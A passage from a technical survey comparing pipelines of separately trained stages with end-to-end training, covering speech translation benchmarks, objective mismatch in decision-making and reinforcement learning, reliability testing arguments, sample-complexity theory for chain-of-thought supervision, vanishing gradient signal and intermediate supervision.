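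Direct models can use the same data by also training on recognition and text translation, or by starting from models trained for those tasks. Sperber and Paulik warned that this might bring back the cascade's weaknesses. For example, a model that learned to translate mostly from text may make less use of intonation. They expected a trade-off between using data efficiently and keeping the theoretical advantages of a direct design.

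Speech language models are the latest attempt to combine the advantages of both approaches. Each adds an audio encoder to a large language model trained on text, so it can take in speech without a written transcript. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Hearing to Translate test suite, compared six of these models with 12 cascades and four older direct models. The tests covered 13 language pairs and conditions such as background noise, accents and long talks. All the main systems had fewer than 32 billion parameters.

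Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the best speech language models matched or beat them in several settings. The older direct models trailed both. In a small human evaluation, one cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, one speech language model 80.4 and one older direct model 78.3. With 60 items for each of eight language pairs, the first two scores are too close to rank with much confidence. The order also varied by language pair, with the cascade scoring highest by a wide margin from Italian to English but lowest from English to Spanish.

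Error propagation should hurt cascades most when the audio is poor. Two of the conditions test this directly, and the results matched the prediction. With other voices in the background, every system lost at least 38% of its score, and all but one of the speech language models held up at least as well as the cascades. Papi and colleagues read the outputs and found that recognisers often invented text when the audio was noisy. The language models that came next had no audio to check against, and they repeated or amplified the invented text.

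Cascades did better on emotional speech than every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni, even though the loss of intonation should hurt them there. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the automatic measure is a text model that scores the translation without using the recording. A system can therefore gain little from catching the speaker's tone.

The most informative comparison holds the language model fixed. Qwen3-Omni is built on the language model Qwen3, so Papi and colleagues also made four cascades that paired different recognisers with Qwen3. The scores come from an automatic measure with a maximum of 100.

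| Test set and direction | Qwen3-Omni | Cascade with Whisper | Best of the four cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

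The joint model beats the Whisper cascade in every row. It still wins five of the seven rows when the best recogniser for the cascade is chosen separately for each test, an advantage no single cascade would have in use. The margins are small, and Qwen3-Omni needed extra training to connect speech to the language model, while the cascades used existing parts without further training. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of removing the transcript. But the cascades' earlier lead mostly disappears once the joint model starts from the same language model, which suggests that much of that lead came from better-trained parts.

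A cascade is less useful where those well-trained parts are missing. Tibetan has few labelled recordings, and *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that a speech language model built for its dialects translated speech better than the cascades it was tested against. Training a cascade also requires transcripts, which are hard to collect for languages with little standardised spelling. Bérard and colleagues mention a project on spoken Arabic dialects that put a large effort into transcription, which often required a detailed guide for the transcribers first.

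## When each stage is tuned for the wrong goal

Objective mismatch occurs when a stage's gains on its own measure do not carry over to the whole system. Unlike error propagation, which begins with a mistake in an earlier stage, it can arise even when every stage scores as well as it can on its own measure, because that measure may leave out what matters to later stages. Word error rate, for example, counts mistaking "the" for "a" and mistaking "can't" for "can" as one error each, although only the second would spoil a translation into Russian. Object detection scores in driving have the same weakness if they ignore which missed objects would change the car's path.

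Much of the theory concerns systems that make decisions in two steps, a design called predict-then-optimise. A learned model predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times, and an algorithm then picks the decision that would cost least if the predictions were right. According to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), this is still the dominant approach in many applications. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction of a true quantity $t$, $w(f(x))$ the decision that follows from it, and $c(w,t)$ the cost of that decision. Engineers usually train $f$ to lower the first of these losses, while the system's users bear the second:

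$$\text{prediction loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-t)^2\big] \qquad \text{decision loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[c(w(f(x)),\,t)\big]$$

Suppose a driver has two routes to work, which really take 20 and 22 minutes, and follows whichever one a predictor says is faster.

| | Route A | Route B | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 20 | 22 | | A | 0 |
| First predictor | 30 | 32 | 100 | A | 0 |
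| Second predictor | 21.5 | 21 | about 1.6 | B | 2 |

The second predictor is far more accurate but leads to the worse decision. The choice depends only on the difference between the two routes' times. The first predictor is 10 minutes too high on both routes, so its errors cancel. The second is 1.5 minutes too high on one route and 1 minute too low on the other, which is enough to reverse a true difference of 2 minutes. *PolyStepOR* (2026) states more generally that large errors may leave a decision unchanged, while small errors near a decision boundary can make it much worse.

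The same reasoning applies to choosing which data to collect. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, argues that engineers should not choose data purely by how uncertain the predictions are. If a third route takes between 40 and 60 minutes and another route always takes less than 40, better predictions for the third would never change the driver's choice.

The first predictor is better only for this use. A driver who relied on it to decide when to leave home would arrive 10 minutes early every day. Training a predictor for one decision can therefore make it worse for others, which is a problem when several systems share its output.

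Joint training would lower the decision loss directly, but the chosen route jumps from one option to the other, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it was for the hard choice between *mère* and *mer*. Engineers therefore replace the route optimiser with a smoother version during training.

### Better predictions and worse control

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act, offers an experimental test. In the model-based kind, a network is trained, without regard to reward, to predict what will happen after each action. A planner then uses those predictions to choose the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward.

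In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) examined whether networks that predicted better also produced better control. They compared 1,000 networks on balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 on making a two-legged "half cheetah" run, both in simulation. For each network, they measured the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood, which is higher when the network gave more probability to what happened next.

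The result depended on the data used to calculate the likelihood. On recordings of expert control, networks with higher likelihoods tended to earn more reward. On data spread across the full range of situations, there was no clear trend, probably because the planner visits only a small part of that range and benefits little from accuracy elsewhere. The relationship was somewhat stronger when the researchers scored the networks on unbroken stretches of movement instead of shuffled moments. A better measure can therefore reduce the mismatch without joint training.

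The mismatch also appeared during training. On the cart task, the reward reached its maximum of about 180 well before the prediction error reached its minimum. In another experiment on the same task, the reward peaked and later fell while the error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would have produced a worse controller.

Lambert and colleagues deliberately attacked a network that earned a reward of 176. They tried to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood, a measure of how well the network predicts, by changing only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that good prediction does not guarantee good control, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces such a network.

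One cause is that engineers usually train the network on single steps, while the planner looks many steps ahead. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists this build-up of errors among the main sources of mismatch. Suppose two networks each misjudge the cart's movement by 1 millimetre per step. After 25 steps, the first is 25 millimetres out because it always errs to the right, while the second is typically about 5 millimetres out because it errs to the left or right at random. Their one-step errors are equally large, but the planner would do better with the second network.

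Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to situations close to the best path. This helped on the cart task when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Focusing too narrowly on that path also hurt performance, because the network could not cope when the cart strayed from it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed several families of remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still described how best to learn the model as unresolved.

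### Perfect predictions of the wrong statistic

Mismatch can matter even when the predictors are as good as they can be, as Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021) show in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*. Joint training can therefore do more than shift prediction errors to where they do least harm. When a quantity varies at random, a predictor has to summarise it, and a two-stage system must choose the summary in advance, usually the mean.

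In their main counterexample, the cost of a decision is the product of two correlated quantities. Say a delivery company wants to minimise total delay, which is the number of parcels times the delay per parcel, and has two routes to choose from:

- On the first route, half the days bring 10 parcels and no delay. The other half bring no parcels and a delay of 10 minutes per parcel. The total delay is always zero.
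- On the second route, there are always 4 parcels and a delay of 4 minutes per parcel. The total delay is always 16 minutes.

Perfect predictors report the true means, which are 5 parcels and 5 minutes for the first route. The optimiser multiplies them, gets 25, and chooses the second route. The company loses 16 minutes every time, although a route with no delay was available. The mistake is in multiplying the means:

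$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The two-stage system leaves out the covariance, which measures how the two quantities vary together and is −25 here. In general, the first route's quantities are 0 and $N$ in either order, and the second route's are both fixed at $N/2-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The loss is then $(N/2-\varepsilon)^2$ per choice, or $d(N/2-\varepsilon)^2$ for $d$ such choices, so there is no limit to how much worse the two-stage system can do.

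Cameron and colleagues also prove that a two-stage system with perfect predictions of the means is optimal if the cost is linear in the predicted quantities, such as a sum of travel times. It is also optimal if the cost multiplies two quantities that are independent given the predictors' inputs. Qi, Grigas and Shen (2021), in *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization*, similarly state that a single predicted value is enough for a linear objective, while a nonlinear one generally requires the whole distribution.

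A jointly trained system can solve the parcel problem by changing what it sends across the interface. For the first route, it could report 0 parcels and a delay of 1 minute, which multiply to the correct total of zero. Neither number is a good forecast of the actual parcel count or delay, so they would mislead an engineer who read them as forecasts.

A pipeline can also solve this problem by predicting the total delay directly. Cameron and colleagues' own simulation supports this. A company had to choose one of 20 sites for a depot serving 20 customers. A factor such as rain affected both demand and travel times for half of the sites. The jointly trained system matched the best achievable result at every level of correlation, while the two-stage system fell further behind as the positive correlation grew. The benchmark for the best result was a simple pipeline that averaged past values of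 demand times travel time and then optimised. The two-stage system did worse because of which quantities it predicted, and either joint training or predicting the total delay would correct this.

With negative correlation, the two-stage system misjudged the costs badly but still tended to choose the right site. As in the example of the two routes to work, a wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the decision. Cameron and colleagues found published systems for buses, shared taxis and supply chains that multiply separate predictions in this way, but could not obtain the raw data, so it is unknown how much those systems lose.

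Joint training can change the values that pass through an interface, but it cannot make the interface carry information it has no way to represent. Suppose that two events always happen together or not at all, but the interface carries a separate probability for each, and the optimiser treats the events as independent. Any probabilities that allow for both events happening and for neither happening also allow for just one happening. Cameron and colleagues give a case in which the best decision would be disastrous if only one event happened, so the optimiser never chooses that decision, whatever probabilities it receives.

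### When separate training wins

Joint training can do worse than separate training even with plenty of data, as Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. They compare two ways of fitting a model of an uncertain quantity. Separate estimation uses maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The integrated method picks the parameters whose decisions would have had the lowest cost on the same data. They judge both by regret, the extra expected cost compared with the best possible decision.

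If some setting of the parameters describes the world exactly, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. But separate estimation does better for large $n$, and its regret is no more likely than the other method's to exceed any given threshold proportional to $1/n$.

Near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in the parameters. The Cramér–Rao bound sets a lower limit on how much an estimate must vary from sample to sample, and maximum likelihood reaches that limit as the data grow. The integrated method uses the data only through the loss from decisions, which can discard useful information.

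One example is the newsvendor problem, which Elmachtoub and colleagues included in their experiments. A newsagent decides how many papers to order each day, and loses 1 dollar for each unsold paper and 1 dollar for each missed sale. The best order is the median demand. Suppose the newsagent models demand as a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown centre.

If demand really is normal, its mean and median are equal. Separate estimation sets the order to the average of past demand, and the integrated method sets it to the median. Both approach the right answer, but in large samples the median's variance is about 1.57 times the average's, so the integrated method's expected regret is about 57% higher.

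Now suppose the model is wrong, and customers want 10 papers on 80% of days and 60 on the rest. Separate estimation leads to an order of 20, the mean, which costs $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 40 = 16$ dollars a day. The integrated method leads to an order of 10, which costs $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ dollars. Separate estimation therefore costs 6 dollars a day more, and more data will not help. A better model of demand would help, because a newsagent who noticed the two kinds of day could estimate separately and still order 10.

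### How wrong the model has to be

Under a literal reading of the 2023 result, the preferred method switches as soon as the model is slightly wrong. This is of limited practical use because nearly every model is slightly wrong. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one by splitting regret into three parts.

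| Part of the regret | Cause | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The model cannot describe the world exactly | Integrated, or equal |
| Shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Estimation error around a decision that is not the model's best | Integrated, or equal |
| Shrinks as $1/n$ | Ordinary estimation error | Separate, if the model is right or nearly right |

The middle part arises because separate estimation with a wrong model settles where the cost curve still slopes. At an order of 20 papers, each extra paper costs the newsagent another 60 cents a day, so even a small error in the estimate matters. The integrated method settles at the lowest cost the model allows. If the cost curve is smooth, its slope there is zero, so small errors have little effect.

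Which method does better therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the model. Suppose a wrong model adds 0.01 to the regret of separate estimation per decision, while its steadier estimates reduce regret by $5/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Ignoring the middle part, separate estimation does better with fewer than 500 examples and worse with more. Elmachtoub and colleagues also show that with a nearly correct model, separate estimation can make very large regrets less likely, which may matter more than the average when a single bad decision has serious consequences.

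As a practical rule, the worse the model of the intermediate quantity, the stronger the case for joint training. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of research that integration is valuable when prediction and decision performance are misaligned. The rule also fits the record in speech translation, where cascades did well with strong recognisers and fell behind without them, as for Tibetan. The speech case is only an analogy, because the basic version of the 2023 theorem requires a model with no more parameters than the decision has dimensions, and speech networks have far more.

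## How much data and gradient signal end-to-end training needs

A newsagent can fit a demand model from a few hundred days of sales, but a system that drives a car needs far more data, first to learn the task and then to show that it fails rarely enough to use. Some defenders of separate stages argue that joint training needs much more data for both purposes. Others argue that the training signal in joint training can be too weak to learn from, however much data there is.

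### Showing that failures are rare

If a finished system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it gets through $n$ random tests without a failure with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Suppose a system is allowed to fail at most once in a million tests on average. A system exactly at this limit has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row. A system that fails twice as often has about an 82% chance, so passing them all hardly distinguishes the two. It takes about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. In general, showing that a failure rate is below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ tests.

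Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that an end-to-end system must meet this requirement, but a system with meaningful parts can avoid it. Both authors worked for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, so their employer had a stake in the answer.

One argument for modular pipelines concerns failures that require several things to happen at once. For example, a car may hit another vehicle only if its detector misses one that is in a dangerous position. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 shows a vehicle in a dangerous position, and the detector misses a vehicle in 1 image in 10,000. If misses are no more common among the dangerous images, both happen in at most 1 image in 10 million. Confirming that directly would take tens of millions of images, while a few hundred thousand would give good estimates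 of the two separate rates.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend the assumption by arguing that nearby vehicles are easier to detect and that unusual ones are more likely to be at the roadside. That is plausible on average, but an overturned lorry across the lane is both unusual and dangerous.

The general version allows some dependence. Suppose a failure requires $T$ events $z_1, \dots, z_T$, and that the earlier events raise the probability of the next one by a factor of at most $c$. Then

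$$P(\text{failure}) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

In their example, there are three events, each with a probability of about one in a million, and $c = 1.1$. The bound is $1.1^3 \times 10^{-18}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By their formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three events would support this bound with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take more than $2 \times 10^{18}$ examples.

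The result depends almost entirely on $c$. If the three events always coincide, the probability of failure is $10^{-6}$, which is 750 billion times the bound. If each event leads to the next just 1% of the time, the probability is $10^{-10}$, still about 75 million times the bound.

$c$ is hard to establish by testing. To check that the second event stays near one in a million after the first has happened, engineers need about a million cases of the first, which takes $10^{12}$ examples. The same check on the third event takes about $10^{18}$, roughly as many as the direct test. Engineers could cover the camera and test the radar alone, but this would not reproduce whatever made the camera fail on the road. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They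 argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

Because a car can fail in many ways, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the bounds for its parts and include a last term for failures that happen even when every part works. They give a sudden tyre explosion as an example and assume the term is close to zero. But this term also covers every hazard the designers left off their list, and measuring it would again take on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples.

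### Do separately built parts fail separately?

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently on 1 input in 1,000, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

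Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran 27 independently written versions of a program on one million tests. Versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Multiplying the failure rates therefore overstates the benefit of voting, though the result does not show that voting is useless. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment, and pointed out that it had examined only the statistical independence of failures, one aspect of the method.

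The strength of the link varies with the kind of program. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* tested 20 equivalent programs and found 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were positively correlated. Ordinary testing would have caught most of the shared faults, and the only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. A researcher who tests compilers reports on Regehr's blog that two independent compilers had never produced the same wrong result in that work. The suggested explanation is that compiler bugs usually lie deep in the optimiser, where each compiler works differently, while more of the difficulty in Knight and Leveson's programs lay close to the specification that all the programmers shared. Such experiments have become cheaper because language models can now write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version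 programming?* (2026) notes.

None of these experiments involved neural networks. A network's training data largely serve as its specification, so two networks trained on the same images probably share the same gaps. A camera and a radar respond to different physical signals, so it is more plausible that they fail separately.

The argument also supports pipelines less than it first appears to, because it applies only when several events that engineers can measure separately must all happen before the system fails. Training the stages separately is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Two end-to-end networks would qualify if one used the camera, the other used the radar, and the car braked whenever either detected danger. A speech translation cascade would not, because a mistake in either stage alone can spoil the translation, so the probabilities of failure add up instead of multiplying.

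### Learning a chain of steps from its final answer

End-to-end training also needs enough data. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a model for comparing sample complexity with and without labels on intermediate steps. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. In the model, an unknown rule reads a string of 0s and 1s and adds one more symbol to the end. The rule then runs again on the longer string. After $T$ steps, the last symbol is the answer.

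Under step-by-step supervision, each training example contains all $T$ symbols, like a worked solution, while under end-to-end supervision it contains only the starting string and the answer. In both cases, the test is to predict the final answer for new strings.

The number of examples depends on how flexible the possible rules are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of labels. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. Some threshold gives either label to any single number, but no threshold gives yes to 3 and no to 5. For ordinary learning without hidden steps, the sample complexity is, up to a constant factor,

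$$m \approx \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of missing that target.

Joshi and colleagues proved that when the training data contains only final answers, sample complexity grows at most linearly with the number of steps, $T$, and that it does grow linearly for some classes of one-step rules. When the data shows every step, sample complexity grows at most with the logarithm of $T$. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then proved that in this second case it need not grow with $T$ at all if the VC dimension of the one-step rules is finite. They also proved that with only final answers, nearly any growth rate from constant to linear occurs for some class.

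Worked solutions help because each one supplies $T$ examples of the same rule. A final answer leaves the path to it hidden, and many different paths can end in the same symbol. One of the constructions by Hanneke and colleagues makes the difference concrete. Each rule contains a hidden sequence. If the input is the beginning of that sequence, the rule produces the next symbol, and otherwise it produces 0. Let the hidden sequence begin 000101, and let $T = 3$:

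| Starting string | Symbols produced | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The three final answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth symbols of the hidden sequence. Those symbols could be anything, so knowing two of the answers does not help predict the third. The worked solution for 000, however, contains all three. With longer chains there are $T$ such strings, so learning from final answers takes a number of examples proportional to $T$, even though the one-step rules have a VC dimension of only 1.

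Hanneke and colleagues get slower growth by fixing most of the hidden symbols at 0. If only the symbols at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on can vary, a chain of 100 steps has at most ten that do, and the sample complexity grows with the square root of $T$. They also prove that no measure like the VC dimension can, in general, identify the classes with slower than linear growth and bound that growth. A designer therefore has no general way to tell whether learning a long task from final answers will take few or many examples.

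These theorems apply better to a language model writing a long solution than to a speech cascade. They assume that every step uses the same rule, while recognition and translation need different rules. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step has its own rule, the sample complexity grows in proportion to $T$ even with worked solutions. A cascade has only two or three stages, though, so growth with $T$ matters little. The theorems also assume that each problem has a single correct answer and that the class contains the true rule.

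Language models choose their words partly at random, and *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) adds this randomness to the model. There is then no general limit on how many times more final answers than worked solutions training can require to reach the same accuracy. For one natural class of rules, which base each step on the last $d$ symbols, chains of $d^2$ steps need about $d/\varepsilon$ worked solutions or about $d^2/\varepsilon$ final answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, so when $d = 100$ training takes about 100 times as many final answers as worked solutions.

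Computing time can be a bigger obstacle than data. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that take a weighted sum of the last $d$ symbols and compare it with a threshold. About $d^2/\varepsilon$ final answers contain enough information to learn such a rule, however long the chain is. But no algorithm can learn it from final answers alone in polynomial time, assuming that certain small circuits are hard to learn, which would follow from standard assumptions in cryptography. When the training data includes worked solutions, linear programming finds a suitable rule efficiently. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove a similar gap for the random version, under a different hardness assumption.

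### When the whole task is easier than its parts

Joshi and colleagues also give a construction in which end-to-end learning is easier. The first step looks up an arbitrary yes or no for each of $D$ possible inputs, and the second step outputs 0 regardless of the first step's result. Learning the first step therefore takes a number of examples proportional to $D$, while learning the final answer takes none.

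Stages in real pipelines can have a milder form of the same problem, as when a recogniser learns to tell "a" from "the" for a translation into Russian, which has no articles. An algorithm given intermediate labels can ignore them and learn only from the final answers, so the labels do not make learning harder. The waste comes from requiring every stage to be accurate on its own measure, and from paying people to write labels that the final task does not need.

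### When the gradient carries almost no signal

Even with plenty of examples, gradient descent can fail to find a solution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with their line-slope task, whose answer is whether the number of downward slopes is odd or even. After 20,000 training iterations, the end-to-end version had learned the task with one or two images but did no better than guessing with three. The version that also learned from the correct slopes succeeded with three or more images after 2,500 iterations.

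A simplified calculation shows why each extra image hurts. Write each slope as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the right answer is the product of the slopes, and let the second network multiply the slope network's scores. Suppose the untrained slope network is right 55% of the time. The average product of its score and the true slope is then $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$. In the gradient for one image's score, this factor appears once for every other image:

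| Images | Signal if the slope network is right 55% of the time | Signal if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.73 |

Going from one image to three shrinks the gradient signal about 100-fold, but the random variation between examples does not shrink in the same way. The number of examples needed to average out that variation is proportional to one over the square of the signal, so it grows about 10,000-fold. Labels on the individual slopes avoid this increase, because the gradient from those labels does not pass through the other images.

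Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove a more general bound. Let $h$ be the unknown target function, $p_w(x)$ the network's output and $g(x)$ the derivative of that output with respect to the weights $w$. For squared error, the gradient is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_w(x) - h(x))\,g(x)\big]$$

The target appears only in the term $\mathbb{E}[h(x)g(x)]$, which measures how well $h$ correlates with $g$. Now consider a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible targets that are uncorrelated with one another. By a standard inequality, the squares of these correlations, added up over all the targets, cannot exceed the average squared size of $g$. If $G^2$ is an upper limit on that size, then

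$$\mathrm{Var}_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\big(\nabla F_h(w)\big) \le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

This variance measures how much the gradient differs from one possible target to another. When the variance is tiny, the gradient is nearly the same whichever target is correct, so following the gradient does little to find the right one.

Parity functions are an extreme case. Each indicates whether the number of 1s among some chosen input bits is odd or even, and any two agree on exactly half of all inputs. With 30 bits there are $2^{30}$ parities, about a billion, so the variance is at most about a billionth of $G^2$. In the researchers' experiments on random parities, a small network did no better than guessing at around 30 bits. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger or deeper network would not remove the difficulty.

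For an idealised version of the line-slope task with $k$ images of $d$ pixels, they prove that the variance is at most

$$G^2 \cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{d}}\right)^{k}$$

With $d = 784$, as in the experiment, and the unknown constant left out, the factor multiplying $G^2$ is about 0.09 for one image, 0.02 for two and 0.004 for three. This steady decline does not by itself explain why training broke down at exactly three images. The researchers also measured the signal-to-noise ratio in the real network before training. With three or more images, it was so small that noise and rounding errors could hide the signal completely. They therefore attribute the failure to uninformative gradients, whereas an earlier study of a similar task attributed failure to local minima, which are settings that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

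### Stacking modules that are easy to train alone

Glasmachers demonstrated a different kind of failure with very simple modules. Each module receives one of ten symbols, passes it through four units and must reproduce the same symbol. A single module has only 94 weights and learns easily. Chaining several modules doesn't change the task, since the last one must still reproduce the original symbol. But the training effort grew roughly tenfold with each added module, up to four. With five modules, eight out of ten runs reached the limit of a billion gradient computations without solving the task.

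Adding these modules to a reader of handwritten digits also impaired the reader's learning. The reader reached about 99.3% accuracy alone, but with two modules added, it learned to recognise all ten digits in only three runs out of ten. With four modules, none of its layers learned anything useful. Starting the reader with well-tuned filters did not fix the four-module system, although training did not destroy those filters.

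In another test, a simulated robot had to plan five moves ahead. One module, the world model, learned how the world responds to each move, and another, the planner, learned which moves to choose. Trained together, they solved the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Each module learned without trouble when trained alone, and training the world model first on random moves prevented this failure. The world model needed varied moves to learn from, and the planner needed an accurate world model to choose good moves.

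Glasmachers calls these examples "necessarily somewhat contrived" and does not offer a general replacement for joint training. The stacked modules are also a poor match for modern networks. Their sigmoid units have a slope of at most 0.25, so each one shrinks the gradient that passes back through it. Many later networks have shortcut connections that carry signals around a layer. A shortcut around each module would solve the copying task outright, so the result depends heavily on the design of the modules.

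### What changes when the network is already trained

Most joint training today starts from trained weights, which removes much of the difficulty. In the simplified line-slope calculation, raising the slope network's initial accuracy from 55% to 95% increases the signal for three images from 0.01 to 0.81. This may help explain why joint training could benefit the cheque reader and the joined speech translator of Bahar and colleagues, both of which had stages that already worked. Glasmachers' test with well-tuned filters suggests that one good stage is not enough if several untrained ones follow it.

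The gradient signal also depends on whether the final task allows partial success. A parity answer is useless until every part is right, but a translation gets slightly better with one more correct word, and a loss that rewards that improvement gives gradient descent a useful signal from the start. The parity bound therefore does not imply that speech translation or driving is hard to learn end to end, and direct speech translators do learn from random weights.

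Some later results strengthen the case for intermediate labels. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) note that the 2017 analysis showed a stronger signal with such labels but did not prove that learning would succeed. They prove that it does for parities over an unknown half of the input bits. The network first learns the parities of pairs of bits, then combines them into larger groups until it has the answer. A simple recurrent network trained this way learns the task in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. They extend the result to every yes-or-no problem solvable in polynomial time.

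Their proof also shows that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, each measured when the earlier results are correct. The network has more room to compute as well as more labels, because it writes down each intermediate result and reads it back. Language models had both advantages in a cited experiment, where they added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy when they wrote out the intermediate calculations, compared with about 35% when they didn't.

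Final answers can provide enough training signal if a pretrained model can already solve short problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which one fixed rule updates a state at every step, such as keeping a running total on a clock face. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, would complete a 10-step block correctly about 35% of the time but a 100-step chain only about once in 38,000 attempts. If training relied only on correct answers to the full chain, it would almost never receive a useful signal.

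Their algorithm avoids this by making its own curriculum. It learns short blocks using a checker of final states, then joins them to solve longer problems. They prove that the starting model needs a reasonable chance of success only on the short blocks, an exponentially weaker requirement than success on the whole chain. The proof assumes that the previous state and current input alone determine each new state. People don't have to label every step, but the algorithm still has to divide the chain into parts it can learn.

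## Training the intermediate steps as well as the final output

When the final answer alone gives too weak a training signal, engineers can add correct answers for some of the steps and still train the whole system together. This is intermediate supervision. Each labelled step $i$ gets an auxiliary loss $L_i$, and training lowers the total

$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much an error in step $i$ counts relative to an error in the final output. If every weight is zero, the system learns only from the final output. When the weights are large, the early layers learn mostly from their own labels, as they would in a pipeline.

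Systems that use this formula can differ in whether the final output depends on the labelled step. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, trained a network to judge which of four driving actions are possible and which of 21 explanations, such as a red light, apply. Both outputs use the same image features, but the action does not depend on the explanation. The network could stop for a parked car but report a red light, and engineers could remove the explanation output after training without changing how the car drives. In the networks that Wies and colleagues analysed, by contrast, each intermediate result becomes input for the next step, so an error in one can make the final answer wrong.

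The losses can also conflict. Suppose two parameters are shared by both tasks, and the gradient is $(2, 1)$ for the final loss and $(-3, 1)$ for one auxiliary loss. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the final loss by about

$$-\eta\,\big[(2,1)\cdot(2,1) + \lambda\,(2,1)\cdot(-3,1)\big] = -\eta\,(5 - 5\lambda)$$

The final loss falls half as fast with $\lambda = 0.5$ as it would without the auxiliary loss, stops falling with $\lambda = 1$, and rises with $\lambda = 2$.

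### Hints about shapes

In *Knowledge Matters*, first submitted in 2013, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) attributed failures like the one on the line-slope task to local minima, and also tested intermediate labels, which they called hints. Their task is to decide whether three shapes in a small black-and-white image, rotated and sometimes doubled in size, are all of the same kind. The first part of their network examines each of 64 squares in the image and produces 11 numbers per square. The second part takes all these numbers and gives the answer.

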